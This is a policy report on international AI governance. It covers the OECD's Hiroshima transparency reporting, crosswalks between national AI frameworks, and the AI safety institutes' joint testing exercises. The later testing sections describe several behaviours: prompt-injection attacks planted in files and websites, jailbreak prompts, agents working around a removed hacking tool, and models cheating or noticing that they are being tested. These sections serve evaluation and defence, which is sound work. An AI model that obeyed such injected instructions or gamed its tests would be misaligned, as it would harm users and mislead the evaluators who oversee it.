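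The biggest change is that tick-boxes have replaced many of the essay questions. Respondents state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use AI systems, and the form marks which questions are relevant to each role. Only model developers, for example, need to consider the question about sources of training data. Respondents can also select the tools they use from an existing OECD catalogue.

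Several questions now cover AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision. Developers and users of agents tick the controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, ways for a person to interrupt it, and logs of its actions. These controls are relevant to incidents like Anthropic's visa applications.

Tick-boxes let a researcher count in a few minutes how many organisations use outside testers. In 2025, the same count would have required reading every report and deciding what each company meant by "external". However, a developer can tick the same box whether it gave outside experts three months with a model or an afternoon.

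### Who reports and who is missing

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced 19 participating organisations in April 2025. The first version of the reporting framework had produced 25 reports by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0, and its register shows four more by the end of November.

Of the 31 reports, nine came from France, seven from Japan, six from the United States, four from Canada and one from Germany. The other four came from India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea. No French organisation had reported under the first version, so France's G7 presidency in 2026 probably helped with recruitment. No organisation listed under the UK or Italy has reported under either version, even though the framework began under an Italian presidency.

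The 31 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere, as well as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Broad participation is deliberate, and the OECD (2026) says version 2.0 extends the framework beyond large model developers to the companies that build on and use their models. This could help spread good habits, but it also makes the total number of reports a poor measure of how well the framework covers frontier models.

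Some important developers have never filed a report, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI, half of the companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026. Mistral, France's best-known model developer, has not filed one either, although it was among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use version 2.0. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. No Chinese developer has filed a report. At least five of the original 19 organisations, including SoftBank, had not submitted a second report by the end of November 2026, well over a year after their first.

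Companies with weak safety practices have a reason not to take part, so the published reports probably make the industry's practices look better than they are.

### The OECD's study of the first reports

The main systematic study, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), compares 20 organisations' submissions on risk management, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and wider social benefits. It relies on the organisations' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what they are willing to say in public than of what they do.

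The OECD's summary of the results, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes large differences among organisations. Big technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about each model, while those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

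Some of this variation came from the form. Respondents could interpret "advanced AI" broadly and write as much or as little as they liked, and the OECD acknowledges that this sometimes made reports hard to compare. Respondents asked for more structured answers and separate tracks for different roles, and version 2.0 provides both. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributes part of the variation to the unstructured form, and notes that the companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This is a modest sign of interoperability, since it suggests that some companies already design one internal process for several jurisdictions.

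Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honest companies and discourage others from taking part. This is a reasonable worry about a voluntary scheme, because a company that admits a weakness could score worse than one that leaves it out. But a government that wants to use the reports needs to be able to compare them, and will want to know which practices are better.

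The OECD plans another review of reports submitted under version 2.0 by 1 September 2026.

### Two answers about testing

In the original form, the OECD asked developers how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Google's report of the same title (2025) both contain substantial answers. The table also uses their answers to nearby questions.

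| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, model autonomy | Self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, harm to children, persuasion |
| Outside testers | More than 100 people for GPT-4o; UK AISI and US CAISI under their earlier names; the testing organisations METR and Apollo | Outside experts and an unnamed government body for Gemini 1.5; public hacking events |
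| Capability elicitation | Testers of GPT-4o had several months with successive versions | Evaluators add software and other aids to the model |
| Scores or pass marks | None in the answer, which links to longer documents | None in the answer |

These answers show that both companies test for cyber capabilities before release and that both use outsiders, though OpenAI was more open about who the outsiders were. Without the common form, a reader would have had to piece this together from many separate documents.

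Neither OpenAI's nor Google's answer describes the exercises, the number of attempts or the results, so a reader can't tell which company's model was better at hacking or which company tested more thoroughly. Google's list leaves out biological weapons, but Google presented the list as examples, so the omission doesn't show that it ignored them. OpenAI calls its danger thresholds "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, while Google calls its own "Critical Capability Levels", and neither report shows whether a model that crossed one company's threshold would also cross the other's.

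Anthropic's report of the same title (2025) answers the question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub website. Linking saves companies work, and the linked page may well be more detailed than a typical answer. But readers then have to make the comparison themselves, and a company can edit its website after the OECD publishes the report.

Version 2.0 solves only part of the problem. The OECD replaced the open question about testing with a list of methods, including internal and external red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), public benchmarks and elicitation. Developers no longer have to describe how they ran a test, though they still explain in their own words their risk thresholds and how they decide to release a model, including any caveats on their test results. To make results comparable, the OECD would need to request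 the model version, tasks, tools, number of attempts and score for each important evaluation.

### What the institutes contribute

AI safety institutes contribute to the reporting framework mainly by testing models, which gives developers something to report. OpenAI, for instance, cited its work with the British and American institutes as an extra layer of validation for key risks. The institutes do not run the framework or check developers' answers.

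Version 2.0 makes this role more visible. Developers state, once for external red teaming and once for all methods, whether any national institute from the Network is involved in identifying and evaluating risks. They can also report that they share evaluation results directly with institutes. They don't have to say which institute took part, which model it tested or what it found, so a "yes" could mean weeks of pre-deployment testing or something much smaller.

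Japan AISI has helped to promote the framework. Participants at an event it held in 2025 named three challenges: making clear what a report should contain, avoiding rankings and keeping the framework consistent with national laws. Consistency with national laws matters most for interoperability, and an institute has the least control over it.

In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers tried to give the institutes a larger role. They called the revised framework a key platform for making approaches to risk assessment and reporting more coherent. They also promised discussions with members of the Network and the OECD, during France's presidency, to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" (G7, 2026). These discussions could address the problem with the OpenAI and Google thresholds, because the institutes have the expertise to judge whether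 two companies' danger levels describe similar capabilities.

It is unclear whether these discussions have taken place. The ministers held a follow-up meeting online on 20 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair's statement listed both the Network and the reporting framework as existing work the G7 could use, but he mentions no talks on comparability. France's presidency ends on 31 December 2026, and the United States takes over next.

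The G7 has had more visible success in spreading the code to other countries. The Hiroshima Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process, began in May 2024 and had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026, according to 春夏冬. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and other organisations had 52 members in October. The Friends Group announced an action plan for 2026 at a meeting in March, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group CAIDP. The G7 ministers welcomed the plan in May. A larger Friends Group could give developers more reason to report, but governments can join without agreeing to accept the reports for any legal purpose.

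### One report for several governments

The strongest criticisms of the framework are that companies can ignore it and that the OECD doesn't verify what they report. The OECD defends the framework by arguing that aligning the form with several risk-management systems promotes interoperability. A developer could describe its practices once and use the description in many countries.

Developers can reuse some of the content. In version 2.0 of the reporting framework, they explain how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". A company could use much of the same text in the safety framework it must publish in California and in the one it prepares under the EU code of practice. It could also reuse its descriptions of security controls, staff responsibilities and incident procedures. This would save only drafting time, and probably little of it for a large developer with a legal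 department.

The Hiroshima report is less useful as evidence about a particular model because it covers a whole organisation and normally appears once a year. California and the EU want a report on each model, so a company that released four frontier models in a year would still have to prepare four sets of documents for each jurisdiction. The OECD acknowledges this limit in a disclaimer on its register that taking part does not amount to compliance or equivalence with other frameworks.

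Lack of verification is a bigger problem in some countries than in others. If a company publishes the same safety commitments in its Hiroshima report and its California framework, California can penalise it for breaking them. Readers in Japan or Canada can therefore trust those commitments somewhat more, although their own governments could not enforce them. A company that California's law doesn't cover faces no such penalty, so the main safeguard for its report is the risk of embarrassment.

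The framework may be most useful in Japan, the UK and Canada, which have no binding disclosure rules for frontier models. Officials there can read a developer's answers without passing a law or negotiating access, and can ask the developer to explain any that are missing or vague. They could also accept the report as part of a future legal filing, which would give developers a much better reason to complete it carefully. They would first need someone to check the most important answers, and neither the OECD nor any of the institutes currently has that job.

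## Crosswalks between national frameworks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one existing framework with those of another. It is a more modest tool than the Hiroshima form, which gives developers in every country the same new questions to answer. A company that already follows one framework can use the crosswalk to see how much of the other it has covered. Neither government has to change its framework, so an AI safety institute can help make a crosswalk without waiting for a legislature to act.

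NIST, the American standards agency that houses US CAISI, keeps a public list of more than a dozen crosswalks to its AI Risk Management Framework. Only the two with Japan involve an AI safety institute from another G7 country.

### The American and Japanese frameworks

NIST published its framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that design, build or use AI. The framework has four parts (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered outcomes for an organisation to achieve. Govern 1.7, for example, concerns retiring AI systems safely. A companion Playbook groups the outcomes by topic, such as privacy or documentation.

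Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are also voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) first issued them in April 2024. They contain ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, and give separate advice to companies that develop AI, those that provide it in products and services, and those that use it in their business.

Both frameworks cover all kinds of AI, from spam filters to frontier models. They deal more with how a company manages its AI than with how a particular model performs.

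### How to make a crosswalk

A thorough crosswalk takes five steps:

1. Choose two frameworks with similar purposes, and note the version of each.
2. Compare their key terms, since the same word can have two meanings.
3. Match each provision in one framework with the closest provisions in the other.
4. Mark the matches that are only partial and the provisions that have no counterpart.
5. Ask the issuers of both frameworks to check and approve the table.

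Marking partial matches takes the most judgement. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security measures, offers one method. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) labels a partial match "Intersects With" and adds a score for the strength of the match.

NIST and Japan AISI published two crosswalk tables, one on terminology in April 2024 and one on concepts that September, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. Japan AISI (2024) said the purpose was to confirm how the two frameworks relate.

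### Where the terms did not match

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* puts the definitions side by side. NIST took several of its own from ISO documents, while the Japanese definitions come from the Guidelines. This selection shortens the wording:

| Term | NIST framework | Japan's Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Performance holds up in varied circumstances | The same, without serious errors about unrelated events |
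| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | The AI works satisfactorily for the requirements |
| Resilience | The system withstands unexpected events or degrades safely | No definition |
| Explainability | An account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | No definition |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that protect autonomy, identity and dignity | No definition |
| Accountability | No definition | Taking practical and legal responsibility for AI |
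| Human-centric | No definition | Respect for constitutional and internationally recognised human rights |

The NIST and Japanese definitions of robustness are close enough for one test to serve both, but their definitions of accuracy differ more. Suppose an AI system reads X-rays correctly 92% of the time. Under NIST's definition, that figure describes its accuracy. Under the Japanese definition, the system is accurate only if 92% is good enough for the job, so the hospital would also have to write down the level it requires.

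"Transparency" has different meanings in US, EU and Japanese guidance. In a footnote to *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), Japan's MIC and METI explain that NIST separates transparency from explainability and interpretability, while the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines combine explainability with traceability and communication. The ministries use the word broadly, for anything to do with disclosing information. A company that promises a "transparency report" in all three jurisdictions could therefore have to produce three different documents.

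### Matching the provisions

NIST and Japan AISI based the second table on 39 topics from NIST's Playbook. The Playbook already linked each topic to American provisions, and the Japanese side identified the parts of the Guidelines that address it. The final column of NIST's *Crosswalk 2* describes similarities and differences.

Of the 39 rows in the crosswalk, 33 are marked "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means only that no major conceptual difference was identified. The other six rows describe differences. For example, both frameworks mention the danger of adversarial attacks, but NIST also recommends red teaming. On deployment, Japan adds incentives for people to report problems after release.

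Some of the 33 rows are hard to reconcile with the first table. The Guidelines do not define privacy, resilience, explainability or interpretability, yet the rows on these subjects report no differences. The row on security and resilience also cites Japan's principle on education and literacy where the principle on security seems to belong, and a company would notice this only by opening the Guidelines.

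All the topics come from NIST, so the table has no row for a subject that appears only in the Guidelines, such as Japan's principle on fair competition.

The row on testing matters most to AI safety institutes. It matches 21 American provisions with nine references to the Guidelines, again with no differences noted, but it doesn't name a test, a scoring method or a standard for eliciting a model's capabilities. A regulator deciding whether to accept a foreign laboratory's report on a model's hacking skills would learn from it that both governments want testing, but not whether the laboratory had tested the model well.

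### One row in full

An insurer with offices in Chicago and Osaka that wants to retire an AI system it bought to sort claims would look at the row called "Decommission".

The main American entry in the row is Govern 1.7. It calls for organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems "safely and in a manner that does not increase risks", as worded in NIST's crosswalk to an ISO standard. The row also cites Manage 2.4, which covers switching off systems that don't perform as intended.

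The Japanese side lists two items for companies that use AI. Under item U-7 i, a company should give the people concerned clear information and, where reasonable, run a help desk for them. Under U-7 ii, it should keep the provider's documents and follow the service agreement. Neither item mentions retiring a system in the main text of version 1.2. The comment in the crosswalk connects them to retirement by explaining that NIST emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for a safe shutdown, while Japan focuses on what a company must disclose to stakeholders after use ends.

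The insurer's file might look like this:

| Document | Use under the NIST framework | Use under Japan's Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown procedure with named staff | Main evidence | Source of facts for the notice |
| Check of other software that depends on the system | Evidence that the shutdown adds no risk | Not part of the matched items |
| Notice to customers and staff | Supporting evidence | Main evidence |
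| Provider's manuals and service agreement | Useful for planning | Needed |
| Help desk for questions | Not part of the matched items | Expected at a reasonable level |

The insurer could use the same facts for both frameworks: the shutdown date, what happens to the data, who is responsible and who is affected. If it had started with the American framework, it would still have to write a clear notice in Japanese, staff the help desk and check its contract. It would still need a shutdown procedure and a risk check if it had started with the Japanese one. The crosswalk saves the insurer from searching two long documents for the right passages, but it would still have to do most of the work.

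The row is even less useful to a developer. Both Japanese items are for companies that use AI, so a laboratory retiring a frontier model would find nothing in the row about its own role.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Companies can hire auditors to certify that they follow it. Microsoft, rather than ISO, supplied the crosswalk to this standard on NIST's list. The crosswalk matches NIST's outcomes with clauses from the standard's final draft and has no column for differences.

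The table matches Govern 1.7 with an ISO item on operating and monitoring AI systems. The insurer might be able to use its monitoring logs to prove that its system stopped on a certain day, but not that anyone had planned the shutdown safely. HITRUST, an American certification body, is more careful with its own mapping, warning in *What about ISO 42001* that its matched requirements "support but may not fully cover" what the ISO standard expects.

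Singapore is a Network member outside the G7. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) runs AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit. IMDA describes the first crosswalk, which links AI Verify to NIST's framework, as a joint exercise with NIST. The crosswalk table (NIST, 2023) matches the 19 broad categories in NIST's framework with numbered AI Verify processes, but doesn't quote or discuss the processes.

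The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) prints the wording behind the numbers, which shows how loose some matches are. One NIST category calls for organisations to prioritise workforce diversity and inclusion. Its matches include a general process for ensuring data quality and a process for recording where data came from, which mentions using a representative group of people to label the data. A company could do both well and still have no policy on workforce diversity.

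The second Singapore crosswalk is much more detailed. NIST (2025) covers the 212 suggested actions in its profile for generative AI, a supplement to the main framework. Every action has at least one match in AI Verify, but one accountability process is matched to 19 actions. It probably doesn't cover all 19 fully, and the table has no way to show partial matches.

### Voluntary frameworks and binding laws

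Officials have made large claims for these tables. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* that the first crosswalk had made the two countries' frameworks interoperable. When the second appeared, the minister, Josephine Teo, said it would help businesses meet their "AI safety obligations in both countries", according to the AI Verify Foundation. But companies have no legal obligation to follow NIST's framework.

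A better test is whether complying with one framework makes it easier to comply with another, the question Howell and Ifayemi ask in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The Japan–US crosswalk only just passes, by saving a company reading time and some drafting. Howell and Ifayemi also found few conflicts between the American, European, British and multilateral documentation requirements they reviewed, because the requirements contained little detail. A lack of detail may also explain the 33 rows without noted differences.

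A voluntary framework can't satisfy a binding law unless the law gives it that effect. One of NIST's earliest crosswalks, from January 2023, compared its framework with the proposed EU AI Act, 18 months before the final Act entered into force. A developer could use such a table to find the relevant files when preparing documents for the AI Office, but the Office would still judge those documents against the Act. In their Guidelines, MIC and METI similarly tell companies that work across borders to obey local laws.

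*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends crosswalks between pairs of countries as a way for institutes to harmonise frameworks. A crosswalk changes neither text, but it can show the people who draft the next version where to bring the two closer. The first Japan–US crosswalk recorded that Japan's Guidelines had no categories of bias, and version 1.2 of the Guidelines has a footnote that sets out NIST's three. There is no proof that the crosswalk prompted the footnote, but Japan AISI could have passed the finding on. MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026) lists the institute, alongside METI, as part of the working structure for reviewing the Guidelines.

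### Outdated tables

MIC and METI call the Guidelines a living document and have revised them twice, releasing version 1.1 in spring 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Oh-Ebashi (2026), a Japanese law firm, counts new provisions on AI agents and on physical AI, such as robots, among the most significant changes. NIST still lists the 2024 tables, which have no row for either subject. The crosswalk therefore does not help a company that uses agents in both countries with the new provisions on agents.

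Other crosswalks have also lagged behind the documents they cover. In January 2023, NIST compared its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. ISO published the standard that year, but the revised crosswalk dates from August 2025. Microsoft's crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 still refers to a draft. Singapore avoided this lag with its second crosswalk, which IMDA released together with the new version of AI Verify.

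### Who uses crosswalks

There is no public evidence that a company has used one of NIST's crosswalks to reduce its compliance work, or that a regulator has accepted one as any form of proof. NIST's list of crosswalks includes no figures on their use. NIST also states in a disclaimer that listing a crosswalk does not endorse the other framework or imply that either framework fully covers the other.

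Indirect evidence suggests that compliance staff find crosswalk tables useful for organising their work. Microsoft supplied a table, HITRUST made its own, and the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) updates a mapping that the Framework published the year before. Japan's ministries compare the Guidelines with ten other documents, including the EU AI Act, but only in Japanese, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026). Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to the Hiroshima code, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, so a company could consult its AI Verify records when it fills in the OECD's form.

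A regulator would have more reason to use a crosswalk if each row listed the document that proves compliance and how much of the other framework's provision it covers. NIST and Japan AISI could start with the six rows where they have already described the differences.

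## Joint testing and shared evaluation methods

The crosswalk between the American and Japanese frameworks shows that both governments want companies to test their AI, but it doesn't define a good test. The AI safety institutes have worked on that more directly. Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network ran three joint exercises in which they gave models shared sets of tasks, compared results and looked for the causes of any differences. In July 2026, they completed their first joint guidance on testing.

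The models tested in the exercises are now well out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The exercises are still useful as evidence of how much a score depends on who runs the test.

### Why two institutes can score one model differently

A score describes a model together with the set-up in which someone tested it. Two competent institutes can reasonably make different choices on all of the following:

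| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One benchmark (a fixed set of test items) can be much harder than another on the same subject |
| Prompt | Worked examples, or an instruction to reason step by step, can help a model or distract it |
| Language | Most models have learned from far more English than Telugu, and translators add errors of their own |
| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own work |
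| Sampling settings | A higher "temperature" makes the model's choice of words more random |
| Attempts | One success in ten tries is easier than success on the first |
| Grading | A person, a fixed rule and another AI model can mark the same answer differently |

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its reported score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. One institute could correctly report 30% (the average success rate) and another 97% (a measure called pass@10).

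### When a gap is only chance

Two institutes with identical set-ups can also get different scores because one happened to pick easier tasks. For example, if each gives the same model 200 independent tasks from a large pool, Institute A might find a success rate of 50% and Institute B 55%.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the institute repeated the test with new tasks. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 3.54 percentage points for A and 3.52 for B. Since the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.54² + 3.52²), or about 5 points.

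The gap is therefore only one standard error. A 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −5 to +15 points. Even if the two set-ups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

The institutes can learn more by running the same 200 tasks and comparing the results task by task:

| | B's run succeeded | B's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A's run succeeded** | 96 | 4 |
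| **A's run failed** | 14 | 86 |

The scores are still 50% and 55%, but the institutes now know they got the same result on 182 tasks. The whole gap comes from the other 18, which split 14 to 4 in B's favour. The standard error of the difference is √(14 + 4 − 10²/200)/200, or about 2.1 points, and the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, so the gap is probably real. With separate tasks, each institute would have needed more than 1,100 to measure the gap as precisely.

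Pairing helps only if the two runs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which they usually do when both use the same model. Pairing also lets the institutes identify the 18 records to read first.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison might still show a difference between them even though their intervals overlap.

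### The three joint exercises

The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* covers the pilot exercise of October and November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual exercise from February 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part exercise on AI agents. The Network first published the results of the agent exercise in July 2025, alongside its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

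| | Pilot | Multilingual | Agents: fraud and data leaks | Agents: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore; variations by France and South Korea | UK AISI, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models | Two other unnamed models |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | 156 tasks with simulated tools | 119 hacking exercises |
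| Languages | English; 14 in one test | 10 | 9 | Not a variable |
| Grading | Comparison with reference answers | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges | Whether the agent found a hidden text |
| Average scores | 94.8% to 96.4% in maths, after corrections | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers | 46% and 23% safe results | 67.5% and 56.5% on the easier set; 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder one |

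Nine of the Network's ten members contributed to both exercises in 2025. The United States was not listed as a participant in either, although the cybersecurity testers used US CAISI's software version of one benchmark.

### The pilot: an error and a choice

In the pilot's maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

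The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text doesn't answer, so it also shows how readily a model makes something up. Here the institutes chose different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

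The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British one to what it does with little help, so better code could not fix the gap of more than nine points. Two institutes have to agree on which of these they want to measure before they can agree on one number.

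The Network concluded that testers should settle more of their methods before they start and that testing needs native speakers. The US ran the general-knowledge test in 14 languages but gave the model worked examples only in English, and the model did best in English.

### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the first account of the multilingual exercise, reports that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. Institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and graded the answers in languages including French and Kiswahili. For both models tested, acceptability in other languages was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

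Some large gaps did not show in the average. One attack tested was prompt injection, which inserts an instruction that conflicts with the model's original ones. The Japanese team found that it worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The effect of language was also hard to isolate, because one model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

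Institutes often use an AI model to judge answers because human graders are slow and expensive. The most important finding for shared methods was that the AI judge in this exercise disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones.

Human graders and the judge disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human graders rejected 81 of a model's answers. The judge rejected only 41 of those, and none that the human graders had accepted. An institute that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10%, while human graders found 20%.

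The human grades had weaknesses too. Graders could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer, and most languages had few graders. For the agent exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet.

### Unsafe agents and clumsy ones

In the fraud and data-leak tests, the institutes gave each agent simulated tools, such as email or banking software, and three kinds of situation:

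- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. A safe agent refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden malicious instruction. A safe agent doesn't follow it.
- A user's harmless request is unclear or risky, for example to post a list of tweets when one contains a password. A safe agent asks first or leaves out the password.

The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. These pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent that couldn't use its tools failed the unclear requests even if it did nothing dangerous. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

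An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. The Canadian team found that both models, particularly the smaller one, did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even if someone had planted a malicious instruction. The team also saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and suspected that the models were worse at following the planted instructions. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

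Seah and colleagues therefore recommend separate pass rates for each kind of situation. They also warn against reading much into small differences, since two percentage points correspond to about three of the 156 tasks. At a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

AI judges did even worse here than with ordinary answers, disagreeing with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. When one agent received a request to move money from stolen accounts, the judges classified the task as harmless.

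### What mattered in the hacking tests

The cybersecurity team used two benchmarks, Intercode (79 tasks) and the much harder Cybench (40 tasks). Each agent had two common programming tools and ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
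| Different benchmark | By far the largest effect on success |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F changed little |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |
| One programming tool removed | Slightly lower scores; agents usually found a way around it |
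| Extra reasoning instructions | No significant effect |

The temperature result shows that identical settings don't always create identical conditions. Model F had two further settings that limited its choice of words, which probably protected it from the higher temperature. An institute that copied only another's temperature could still have run a different test. (The report's closing summary swaps the labels of the two models, so a reader who checks only the summary would adjust the wrong one.)

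The finding on token limits may not hold for newer models. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable agents could use larger token budgets, so a low limit could hide part of what they can do.

The analysts also found faults in the tests. One Intercode task required agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a download that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A stronger model might have worked around some of these problems, so a faulty test can lower both models' scores and also exaggerate the difference between them.

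Ten attempts at each of 79 tasks don't produce 790 independent results, because some tasks are hard every time. UK AISI's statistical software, HiBayES, accounts for this by modelling results as grouped by task and benchmark. An institute that ignored the grouping would overstate the certainty of its results.

### The 2026 guidance, step by step

Network members agreed on some broad points in San Diego in December 2025, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose, report each evaluation separately, include uncertainty, check their work and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) turns some of these points into practical instructions for outside evaluators. In *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026),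 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the guidance should help organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

Suppose a government hires a laboratory to compare two models' knowledge of chemistry. Under the guidance, the laboratory would go through these steps:

1. **Set the objective.** It writes down why the government wants the comparison and exactly what "knowledge of chemistry" includes. If the government really cares about practical help in a laboratory, exam questions may be a poor measure.
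2. **Choose a benchmark.** It reads some of the questions, checks that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and considers whether the models have already seen them in training. It also checks that there are enough questions to detect the difference that matters.
3. **Design a comparable test.** It grades both models with the same criteria and graders. It may give them different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit the other.
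4. **Elicit the models' capabilities.** It tries different prompts and settings and records every change. It also records whether the developer's safeguards were on and which company hosted the model, because hosts can run the same model in ways that weaken it.
5. **Run and log the test.** It starts with a few questions and then scales up. It keeps the full record of questions, answers and grades, with the model version, code version and settings.
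6. **Look for faults.** It reads samples of the record for misunderstandings, refusals and cheating, such as finding the answers online. It reports any sign that a model noticed it was being tested.

The fourth step guards against inflated scores. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts and reports the best score on the same questions, that score will partly reflect luck. The Network therefore advises keeping separate sets of questions: two to five for first experiments, around 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

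This makes small benchmarks much less precise. If the two institutes in the earlier example each tuned on 150 of their 200 tasks, they would have 50 left for the final score. The standard error of the difference between their scores would double to about 10 points, so the institutes would need more tasks or a paired comparison. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more.

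The guidance covers only automated tests of language models on existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user, which are three of the main ways to test for serious misuse. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. UK AISI says the Network will focus particularly on agents next.

### NIST AI 800-2 and Inspect

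The guidance draws mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The Network's three principles for designing a test (comparability, realism and cost control) follow the NIST document, and the guidance often refers readers to it for details. The Network adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The guidance cites the initial public draft, so NIST could still change parts of the text.

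US CAISI (2026) noted in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including this draft. The common guidance therefore includes American methods, even though the United States was absent from the 2025 exercises. Nine other members, including the EU's AI Office, have now endorsed guidance that relies on NIST's work. This gives laboratories in Washington and Brussels a shared reference, even if their governments disagree about regulation.

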